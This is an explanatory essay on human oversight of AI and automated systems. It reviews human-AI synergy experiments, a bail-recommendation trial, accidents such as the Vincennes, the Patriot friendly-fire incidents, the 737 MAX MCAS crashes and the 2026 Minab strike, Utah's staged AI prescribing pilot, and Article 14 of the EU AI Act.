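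In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 barely improved doctors' diagnoses of written cases, even though the model scored much higher alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors scored 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while the model alone scored 92 percent.

Vaccaro and colleagues also looked for features of the experiments that went with better results:

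| Feature | Gain over the person alone | Result against the better party |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was stronger than the person alone | Larger | Not reported as a clear difference |
| Person and AI did different parts of the task | Larger | Better |
| The AI gave an explanation | Larger | Not reported as a clear difference |
| Participants were online crowdworkers | Smaller | Not reported as a clear difference |

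These findings are exploratory. The researchers tested each feature separately and did not correct for the number of tests, so some differences may be due to chance. The features also overlap. If the experiments that divided the work also tended to recruit professionals, the benefit might come from the professionals. Separating the two effects would require an experiment that varies only the division of labour.

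The result for explanations fits the experiments in which explanations made people accept more of an AI's answers, right or wrong. When the AI is more accurate than the person, accepting more of its answers raises the person's score even if the person gets no better at telling good advice from bad. That would produce augmentation but not synergy. The 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of explanations on augmentation or synergy.

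Division of labour has a better claim to produce synergy, because it can spare the person from having to judge every disagreement. Three experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work in advance:

- Physical therapists reviewed an analysis of each patient and gave the AI feedback on particular features, and the AI then made the assessment. It was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the therapists alone and 87 percent for the AI alone.
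- An AI classified the images on which it was more confident than it expected a person to be, and passed on the rest. Together they scored 84 percent, against 67 for people and 75 for the AI.
- An AI drafted summaries of online posts and people edited them. The results scored 5.5 out of 7, below the 5.8 that people achieved by writing their own.

In the two successes, the person supplied something the AI lacked, and nobody had to choose between two finished answers. Edwards's system from the 1960s divided the work much as the physical therapists' system did. But three experiments are very few, and the editors' result shows that dividing the work can also leave the AI with a part that people do better.

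### Two experiments in which pairs beat both

In the disagreement example, the pair cannot score above 94 because it has no way to correct the six cases in which both are wrong. A conversation might remove this limit. For example, someone stuck on a physics problem can ask an AI for the relevant formula, notice that the AI has misread the question, and correct the mistake.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) found that people working with either of two language models from 2024 scored higher than the people or the model did alone. In the study, 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of the models. Alone, people got 55.5 percent right, GPT-4o got 71 percent and Llama-3.1-8B got 39 percent. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, the researchers estimate that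 GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16.

People also improved on questions that the AI could not answer alone, so they were not simply copying it. On questions where both would probably have failed alone, pairs scored about 4.6 points higher than they would have by always following the more accurate of the two. The people who were weakest alone gained the most, but those who did best alone did not always do best with the AI. People who worked well with the AI tended to write prompts that accounted for the information it already had and what it still needed.

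Unlike the meta-analyses, Riedl and Weidmann define synergy as the gain from working together that neither party's own contribution explains. They applied the same method to Bansal and colleagues' experiment on explanations, in which people could not reply to the AI. In that experiment, pairs did worse than people alone on every question that the AI got wrong. The comparison suggests that conversation matters, although the two experiments also used different questions and AI systems. In the main experiment, the questions had definite answers and nothing was at stake, so a doctor could not count on the same gain when the correct diagnosis is unknown.

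The second experiment, in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), involved a series of decisions. In a classroom, 69 participants played a game in which they ordered stock for a shop, trying neither to run out nor to pay for storing too much. Everyone had help from a conventional ordering formula, and in some rounds a language model added its own recommendation and reasoning.

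| Who made the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Language model, with the formula and occasional guidance from a person | 0.464 |
| Person, with the formula | 0.466 |
| Language model, with the formula | 0.482 |
| Person, with the formula and the language model's advice | 0.534 |

The pair in the last row did about 10 percent better than its better member. The person and the model were almost equally good, which is when synergy is easiest in the disagreement example, and they sometimes made different mistakes. In one round, some deliveries never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock in transit. The model sometimes missed this, and people ordered more to make up for it.

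When the model placed the orders and a person could give it instructions every four turns, the score was no better than the model's own, so the result does not show that people should only supervise. The advantage also varied between the three rounds, with no clear average gain over the better party in the round where the model was strongest. The "person alone" already had a formula's advice, so the comparison shows what a language model adds to an existing decision aid, which is what many companies would want to know.

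### Bail hearings in Wisconsin

Mistakes in these experiments had minor consequences. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) studied real decisions about people's liberty in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* At a first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge either releases an arrested person on a signature or requires cash bail. In randomly selected cases, the judge received a recommendation from a formula that used the person's age and criminal history. The researchers analyzed 1,891 cases.

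The researchers counted a decision as correct if the judge required cash bail from someone who would otherwise have missed court or committed a new crime, or released someone who then did neither. Nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done after a simple release. But chance determined which cases came with a recommendation, so the two groups should have been alike. The researchers could therefore estimate the difference in error rates without knowing either rate.

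With the recommendation, the judge agreed with the formula in about 75 percent of cases, up from 70 percent without it. The error rate did not change significantly. On their own, both the formula and Llama 3, a language model the researchers gave the same facts, would have been harsher, requiring cash from more people who would have caused no trouble.

Here the human apparently decided better than the formula, but the formula's advice did not improve the human's decisions, contrary to the usual pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis. The result also conflicts with Meehl's finding that formulas usually match or beat experts. But Meehl compared predictions, while this formula recommends a decision, which also depends on how much risk the county will tolerate. A more lenient setting might have removed some of the formula's unnecessary demands for cash without changing its predictions.

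Whether the judge was better than the formula also depends on how bad each error is. For missed court dates, Ben-Michael and colleagues found the judge clearly preferable if an unnecessary demand for cash is at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrong release. For new violent crimes, the threshold was 0.35. Someone who thinks a violent crime is ten times as bad as an unnecessary demand for cash has a ratio of 0.1, which is below that threshold, and the data do not show which was better.

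These interim results come from about 40 percent of the trial's cases in one county and concern a simple formula and an early language model. They are good evidence that giving a professional a reasonable recommendation may change very little, but not that a better system would also change very little.

### Errors that an average hides

Few of the experiments in either meta-analysis resemble a bail hearing or an operating theatre. Online crowdworkers supplied 164 of the 370 comparisons in the 2024 analysis, and many of the tasks were low-stakes, such as identifying birds. Crowdworkers may have less reason than surgeons to check an AI's answer, but they may also take less pride in their own. The results could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well professionals decide with AI.

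The meta-analyses also give equal weight to every gain in accuracy, whichever errors it prevents. As Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge, it may be worth including a person who lowers average accuracy if that person prevents rare but very serious errors. Suppose an AI alone makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases, 10 of them fatal, while a person and the AI together make 300 errors, 2 of them fatal. Adding the person lowers accuracy from 98 to 97 percent but prevents eight fatal errors.

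An ordinary experiment would probably miss this. If 70 doctors each judged 30 cases, the AI alone would make about two fatal errors in the 2,100 decisions, and the pairs would make fewer than one on average. The experimenters would see that the pairs were less accurate, but would have too few fatal errors to tell which arrangement was safer.

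## What accidents and field use show about human control

Unlike experimenters, accident investigators start from a fatal error, and they can often reconstruct what the machine displayed and what people did in the minutes before it. But their cases are not a representative sample, because nobody holds an inquiry when an operator corrects a machine without incident. Accidents can therefore show how human control fails, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it works.

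### The *Vincennes* and a climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis system, which tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles against them, followed the airliner from shortly after take-off. Crew members mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards the ship. Captain Will Rogers ordered an attack, and two missiles killed all 290 people on board.

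The ship's own recordings showed the aircraft climbing. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, contradicted much of what Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had first told the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared the two accounts:

| | Crowe's first account | Fogarty's finding |
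|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Height | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Route | Outside the normal air corridor | Inside it |

Aegis had the correct altitude for Flight 655, but its large screens did not show it. Operators had to read it from a small numerical display and compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. The operator who queried the airliner's transponder, which answers a radio query with a code, reported a military code. That code probably came from an aircraft still at the airport, because he had left his equipment set to that distance while the airliner flew on.

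In the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. He thought stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role. Once the crew believed an F-14 was attacking, they made later information fit that belief. Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing of a possible threat.

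David Carlson, the captain of a nearby frigate, followed the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat. People could therefore interpret the situation correctly from the information available. This does not show that Carlson's crew was better, because he was not fighting gunboats at the time.

The case is evidence against dividing work by ability alone. The machine tracked the aircraft and people judged what it was, much as the 1951 list would suggest, but the correct height never reached the man who had to decide. The case also supports Fitts and Jones, who had traced pilots' errors to their instruments. The government partly agreed. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced display changes and psychological testing for Aegis operators, and nobody was disciplined, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

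### Patriot crews and a wrong classification

Fifteen years after the *Vincennes* crew overrode correct data, crews of the Patriot air defence system accepted wrong data. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery queried the aircraft electronically and received no friendly reply. A British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice identifying false alarms. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if the crew had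 waited.

In the F/A-18's case, the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered a battery to ready its launchers but did not order it to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, and the computer fired once the launchers were ready.

These two errors made up 18 percent of Patriot's engagements in the campaign, a rate that the Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted nine engagements of enemy missiles, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success. The two sources are consistent if Patriot engaged nine missiles and two aircraft, both friendly (2 ÷ 11 = 18 percent). A crew could therefore have good reason to trust the system against missiles and almost none when it mistook an aircraft for a missile. The crews' trust lacked what Lee and See call specificity,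 because it did not distinguish between these two situations.

The Board also noted that coalition aircraft had flown some 41,000 sorties near about 60 Patriot units, which gave the system millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Even a tiny error rate per observation would produce a few deaths, but a test with several hundred aircraft could easily have shown no errors.

According to SpaceNews, the Board concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have a greater role in choosing targets. A greater role might have saved the F/A-18, because the Patriot crew that shot it down had not given a final order to fire. It would not have been enough to save the Tornado, because that crew did make the final decision. They needed a reason to doubt the computer and the skill to investigate. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot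 missile friendly fire problems* (2003) found that control officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles and that some of the skills they needed to follow all the air traffic "have atrophied". Bainbridge had predicted this kind of skill loss in 1983.

A 2017 report on Patriot by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, warned that the armed forces were adopting the language of human-machine teaming without learning such lessons.

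### The 737 MAX and a function the pilots did not know about

Unlike Rogers and the Patriot crews, who knew what their machines were for, the pilots of Lion Air Flight 610 did not know that their aircraft had a function called MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had added MCAS to the 737 MAX to push the nose down when a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one.

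On 29 October 2018 that sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees. As the aircraft climbed out of Jakarta, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the speed and height readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. MCAS then pushed the nose down. The captain raised it again with switches on the control column, and MCAS pushed it back down. This happened more than 20 times before the captain handed over to the first officer, who made smaller corrections. The aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

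Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise unwanted movement of the tail within seconds and stop it with a standard procedure. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested this assumption without reproducing the other alarms a failed sensor would set off.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They also knew nothing about MCAS, but with an extra pilot in the cockpit they switched off the electric motor that moved the tail and landed safely. This shows that a crew could recover from the fault, but a safety case should not depend on a third pilot happening to be there.

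Indonesian investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the crash of Lion Air Flight 610. AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) summarises them as design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. In *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), Molloy calls Boeing the catalyst but adds that the crash would not have happened without the other factors.

After the crash, Boeing and the US aviation regulator told airlines how to respond to this kind of failure. Less than five months later, on 10 March 2019, it happened again on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX. The pilots switched off the motor as instructed, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel that moved the tail. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

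The two accidents support Christoffersen and Woods's argument that people must be able to both observe and direct machines. The Lion Air pilots could not see what was moving the tail, and the Ethiopian pilots, who had been told about MCAS, could not redirect it in time. The accidents also expose a weakness in assigning one level of automation to a whole aircraft, since both crews were flying by hand while a powerful automatic function worked against them. Boeing (2019) relieved pilots of a task, rather than training them to do it faster, by redesigning MCAS to compare both sensors, act only once per event, and never push harder than a pilot could pull.

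### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, and Iranian state media reported 182. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with the help of Maven, a system from the company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps officers plan strikes.

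The Pentagon has investigated the Minab school strike but had not released its findings by 26 November, so this account comes mostly from unnamed officials. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, relays what Bloomberg published in September. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Walls and separate entrances later divided it from the compound, and satellite images showed a playground. Some analysts noticed this, but nobody updated the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

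Other reports differ over what mattered most:

- Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts. The warnings appeared in the software that officials used to develop targets.
- Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision.
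- The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite photographs.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Claude, a language model from Anthropic. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News (*Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*) that Claude did not draw up lists of targets. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

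Investigators gave their findings to US Central Command in April. An official told Egypt Independent that the delay since then was due to the need to examine failures that went back years. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to hold the findings back until after the November elections.

If the reports about the database are right, having a person make the final decision gave little protection because the person and the software relied on the same false record. A useful check would have needed a separate source, such as a recent photograph or a public map.

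Such checks may be feasible even at a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds. If each target took one analyst half an hour, the checks would take 500 hours, which would require about 21 analysts on duty at all times for 24 hours. Planners could also have done many of the checks before the war began.

It is too early to call Minab an AI error. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, places it beside a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike there on misidentified people, which killed 10 civilians. Even with the records open, the armed forces may not be able to determine whether AI was at fault. When Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, investigated a death in US strikes of February 2024, a military spokesperson said they could not tell whether specific strikes had relied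 on machine learning. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is about "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Nobody can check an AI system's answer without a record of where AI was used.

### The Air Force's battle management experiments

The US Air Force has tried to measure what AI adds to this kind of work before relying on it. In 2025 it ran a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, worked on simulated problems with and without software from several companies. The second experiment covered only the task of matching a target with the aircraft or weapon best able to deal with it.

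The Air Force reported that the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of people alone. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Breaking Defense quoted Major General Robert Claude as saying that in one comparison, an AI generated ten plans in about ten seconds while people took about 16 minutes to produce three, but that not all of the AI's plans were workable.

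The third experiment gave better results. According to the Air Force, the best program's options were viable 97 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people, who took about 19 minutes. But this compares the best of several programs with people in general, and simulated enemies do not try to deceive the software the way real ones would.

These numbers also change what human control means. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. At 30 seconds each, a battle manager would need two and a half hours to read those 300, so in practice the software has to choose which few to show. If 3 percent are unworkable, nine of the 300 are bad plans, and the battle manager's safety depends on how the software ranks them. An experiment that put a tempting but unworkable plan at the top of the list would show whether battle managers catch it.

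### Utah's staged prescriptions

Utah is testing a different design, in which human control loosens as evidence accumulates. On 5 October 2026 a state-approved pilot began in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. As Becker's Hospital Review describes in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and oversight has three stages:

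| Patients | What the physician does | Can the physician stop an error before treatment? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription | Yes |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards | Not reliably |
| After 500 | Checks a sample each week | No, except by chance |

A physician who finds no serious errors in the first 100 cases can be reasonably sure that the true rate is below about 3 percent, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one. After 500 cases without a serious error, the limit falls to about 0.6 percent. But an error that occurs once in 1,000 prescriptions has a 61 percent chance of not appearing in the first 500.

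This approach is sensible for acne creams, because most mistakes are reversible and the short list rules out the most dangerous drugs. The same numbers would be far too small for a treatment in which one error in 1,000 could kill. The calculation also assumes that the physician notices every error. Studies of automation bias would suggest that someone who has approved 80 sound prescriptions in a row may read the next one less carefully.

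The pilot combines ideas from several older views. It assigns the machine a narrow function, raises the level of automation in steps, and gives the supervisor cases to judge. Unlike most systems with levels of automation, it ties each step to a number of observed decisions.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has written human control into law for a much wider range of systems. Its AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including many in medical devices, hiring, policing and essential services. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

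- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not have applied to Maven.

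These duties are not yet in force. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Article 14 reflects more of the research than a bare demand for human approval would. It names automation bias, and its requirements that overseers understand the system and be able to interrupt it resemble observability and directability. But being aware of a bias is a weak defence against it. The doctors in Qazi's experiment followed planted errors despite their training. A stop button would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew that shot it down saw no reason to stop. The article's effect will depend largely on whether regulators ask companies to show that overseers catch errors or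 only that they have a stop button.

### The case for a human final decision

The best-known argument for keeping a person in charge comes from the night of 26 September 1983. Soviet satellites showed five American missiles on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm because, he later explained, he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed these. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off the warning.

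Unlike the Patriot crews, Petrov had an independent reason to doubt the machine and a second source to consult. His case is a real example of Meehl's "broken leg", a fact outside the formula that justifies overriding it, and anyone who proposes automating nuclear warning has to account for the case. It does not show that another officer would have done the same, or that a person should have the last word when there is no time and no other evidence.

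People also want someone to answer for a death, which a machine cannot do. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that this wish can lead to injustice. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish wrote that the nearest human operator of an automated system may absorb the blame in a similar way, even after having little control over what happened, and so protect the technology and the company behind it.

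In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before hitting her but never identified her as a pedestrian crossing the road. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the driver's inattention, Uber's poor safety procedures and the company's failure to guard against complacency. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

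Operators do not always take the blame. Nobody on the *Vincennes* faced discipline, and after the 737 MAX crashes Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. Public investigators had examined the aircraft's design as well as the pilots' actions, and that seems to have decided where the blame went. Elish's argument therefore counts more against giving people responsibility without the means to exercise it than against human control itself.

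In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, compared what 41 policies require of human overseers with what experiments show people can do. He found that people mostly could not provide the oversight the policies required. Worse, he argues, the promise of human oversight makes officials and the public more willing to accept an algorithm that is not good enough to use, and lets its makers shift responsibility to front-line workers.

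Green's evidence came largely from experiments with laypeople and with tools such as risk scores, so it does not rule out that a well-equipped professional can oversee a machine. Petrov did, as did the Lion Air crew who landed safely, but both cases depended on circumstances that no policy had arranged. Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and let the public review both.

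Utah could run such a test cheaply. During the first 100 prescriptions, the state could slip 20 invented patients with unsuitable prescriptions into the physician's queue and count how many the physician rejects. If the physician approved six of them, the state would know that a clean record of 100 approvals was much weaker evidence of the AI's safety than it appeared, and could fix the review before letting the AI prescribe alone.

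## How far research moved from dividing tasks to managing interaction

Utah's officials had to decide which prescriptions an AI may write, which is a matter of dividing a task, and how a physician checks them, which is a matter of managing an interaction. In the usual account of the field's history, researchers shifted their attention from dividing tasks to managing interaction.

*Challenges of human–machine collaboration in risky decision-making* (Xiong, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reviews work from 1940 to 2021. In its account, Fitts and his colleagues assigned each function to people or machines, depending on which did it better. Later researchers stressed cooperation, then turned to supervisory control as automation increased. Researchers now analyse people and intelligent machines as a hybrid team. The review's open questions still include who should do which task.

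### When each subject became prominent

The dates below mark the work that later researchers built on, so they are approximate.

| Subject | Became prominent | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Function allocation | 1951 | The US was planning new air traffic control equipment |
| Supervisory control | 1967 to 1978 | Computers could control robots on the Moon or under the sea |
| Explainability | 1970s and 1980s, and again from 2016 | Doctors had to judge the advice of expert systems; later, even developers could not follow the reasoning of neural networks |
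| Teaming | 1986 (a pilot's "associate"), 2002 to 2004 ("team players"), about 2020 (human-AI teams) | Pilots had more information than they could use; cockpit computers surprised their crews; machine learning made AI more capable |
| Trust | 1987 to 1994 | Operators rejected good controllers or relied on faulty ones |
| Situation awareness | 1988 to 1995 | Operators were monitoring computers that did much of their former work |
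| Transparency | 2014 | Armed forces wanted one person to direct several uncrewed vehicles |

These subjects overlap too much to form a simple sequence. DARPA was funding a machine crew member before Muir wrote about trust in machines, and explainability became prominent twice. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, includes only five papers from 2014 and three from 2015, but the number rises steadily from 2016. The review suggests that the subject may have been less popular before then, or that researchers were not yet using terms such as "explainable AI".

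### What the publication counts show

Researchers' continued interest in the Fitts list suggests that interaction did not replace allocation. De Winter and Dodou counted the studies published each year up to 2010 that cited the 1951 report or used phrases such as "Fitts list" and "MABA-MABA". The count rose decades after 1951, although it never exceeded 35 a year. They also cite a 1997 review which found that practitioners still used the list, or a variant of it, more than any other allocation method.

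However, the citation count includes rejections, such as Dekker and Woods's attack on the method. The number of scientific papers also grew enormously over those sixty years, so the share citing the list could have fallen even as the count rose. The citations are good evidence that people kept arguing about the list, but the 1997 review is better evidence that they used it.

Begum and Aqlan (2025), in *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming*, searched one database for research from 2000 to 2024 that joins the two subjects. They narrowed 10,058 records to 149 papers for mapping and 17 for close analysis. As printed, the search has no brackets to group its terms, so it may have returned any paper on "task allocation", including papers that had nothing to do with people. The figures therefore don't show what share of teaming research dealt with allocation.

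In one of the 17 papers, a program uses models of a person's trust and workload to reallocate tasks during the work. Another applies interdependence analysis to search and rescue. In work like this, designers still divide tasks, and considering trust and coordination helps them do it.

*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 empirical studies from 2015 to 2025 and reports a shift since 2020 from demonstrations in controlled settings to applied, higher-stakes work. Performance was the main subject of 24 studies, trust of 15, and explainability or transparency of 13. Only eight were mainly about autonomy, which the review defines as the allocation of control between person and AI.

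The reviewers' evidence for a shift is weak. It comes largely from a map that colours each keyword by the average publication year of the papers containing it. If papers on dividing tasks rose from 10 in 2018 to 20 in 2024, while papers on trust rose from 10 to 40, research on dividing tasks would have doubled, but trust would look newer because its average date is later (2022.8, against 2022.0). The reviewers' table of studies also has only five entries from before 2020, and two of those concern emergency response or healthcare. Their search for "human-AI teaming" and similar phrases would have missed most older work on pilots and autopilots.

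Aviation and defence, emergency response, and healthcare together account for 32 percent of the studies, games for 19 percent, and studies with no particular industry for 22 percent. These labels do not necessarily describe where a study took place, because the reviewers classified studies by their task or intended use. A simulated emergency, for example, counts as emergency response. The reviewers put one experiment on a platform called CAJA under healthcare and a related experiment on the same platform under gaming.

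Vaccaro and colleagues plot the growth since 2000 in papers with "human-AI" in the title. Some of this growth is a change of name, since a paper from 2000 about pilots and a decision aid might have used "human-automation" instead. A title is also a poor guide to a paper's evidence. Their AI agents followed citations and found 15,495 records that might contain experiments on people working with generative AI, but only 420 papers met the criteria for the analysis.

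### Sponsors and accidents

The organisations that paid for this research wanted help with practical problems, which changed over time. In 1951 the Air Navigation Development Board needed advice on what to automate because it was planning equipment. The US Navy's research office paid for Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report because the Navy needed work done at depths too great for divers.

By the 1990s aircraft and power plants were already highly automated, and sponsors needed operators to work safely with that automation. NASA supported the 1993 experiments on complacency, and nuclear organisations from many countries paid for control-room simulators at Halden in Norway. When DARPA began its Explainable AI programme in 2016, it wanted people to be able to understand and manage models that developers were already building. Sponsors that have committed to a machine have less use for advice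 on whether to automate. Their needs may explain the growth of interaction research at least as well as any discovery that researchers had been wrong to focus on dividing tasks.

Accidents affected which problems seemed urgent. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators thought a valve had closed because a light showed that the control system had signalled it to close. The US nuclear regulator then required power plants to review their control rooms. After the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655, the US Navy set up a research programme on tactical decisions under stress, which studied how team members share information. In 1994 an Airbus crashed at Nagoya in Japan, killing 264 people, after the first officer accidentally selected a mode for abandoning the landing and the crew struggled against the autopilot. The US aviation regulator responded with a study of how crews and cockpit computers work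 together.

Accident investigators examine equipment already in service, so they readily find faults in displays, training and coordination. They can also question how tasks were divided between people and machines, as they did when they asked why MCAS had so much authority over the 737 MAX. Explainability, by contrast, became prominent again without a single defining accident, mainly because of opaque models, DARPA funding and a European data protection law that many people read as giving a right to explanation.

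### Separate communities

Researchers in several fields worked on much the same problem in different terms. Human factors researchers wrote about operators and automation, and human-computer interaction researchers wrote about users and "intelligible" systems. Researchers in computer-supported cooperative work studied how people coordinate through shared technology. Machine learning researchers wrote programs that defer to a person on difficult cases, and management researchers asked when organisations gain by combining people with AI.

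Some of their ideas were very similar. In 2001 the human-computer interaction researchers Victoria Bellotti and Keith Edwards proposed that a system should inform users of what it knows, how it knows this, and what it is doing as a result. The levels of transparency that Chen, Procci and colleagues proposed for military agents in 2014 include similar information and add predictions. Lucy Suchman criticised AI's rigid idea of plans in 1987, seventeen years before Klein and colleagues called for machines to treat every plan as provisional.

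In *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems* (2018), Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues mapped 289 central papers on explanation and 12,412 papers that cited them. Two topics lie close together on the map if many later papers cited both. Work on explanation in machine learning was relatively isolated from work in human-computer interaction, and newer research on interpretable models had few links to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s.

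Abdul and colleagues suggest that the older methods may have been obsolete, the problems may have been different, or researchers may have neglected earlier work. Neglect seems likely to be part of the answer, since a heatmap on an X-ray gives no medical reason, the same fault Clancey found in MYCIN's rules.

The separation was never complete. DARPA's programme brought some of the older researchers back, and Clancey and Klein helped review the subject for it. Their review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), credits two researchers with arguing in 1990 and 1994 that explanation is a form of cooperative problem solving. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) collected 5,199 papers and found that citations and co-authorship between fields were increasing.

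Research on teaming also looks less divided than the history suggests. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* describes a network of 299 papers published from 2021 to early 2023, linked by the references they share. The papers form five groups that are only modestly distinct, with a separation score of 0.36 (0 is no better than chance and 1 is very strong). The groups differ more sharply in vocabulary. The central papers in the group on robots never use "teaming" for how people and robots work together, although they describe partners pursuing a shared goal.

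But the researchers left 63 papers off the map because they shared no references with the others. Some of those papers may have appeared isolated only because many reference records were incomplete. The claim that these communities seldom cited one another is therefore well supported for explanation research up to 2018, but less so for recent work on teaming.

### A warning repeated after 47 years

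Researchers also repeated earlier findings from their own field. De Winter and Dodou compare the 1951 report with a 1998 report on automation in air traffic control by another panel of human factors specialists. The 1998 panel warned that controllers who came to rely on a computer's advice about conflicts between aircraft might lose the skill to resolve them. Fitts and his colleagues had given the same warning in 1951 about pilots and automatic landing equipment.

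The 1998 panel may have overlooked the earlier report, though the similarity does not prove it. De Winter and Dodou agree with Peter Hancock that people cite the 1951 report far more often than they read it, which would help to explain why its list became famous and its warnings did not. The 1998 panel concluded that research on loss of skill was urgently needed, so almost half a century after the first warning, designers still lacked the measurements to act on it.

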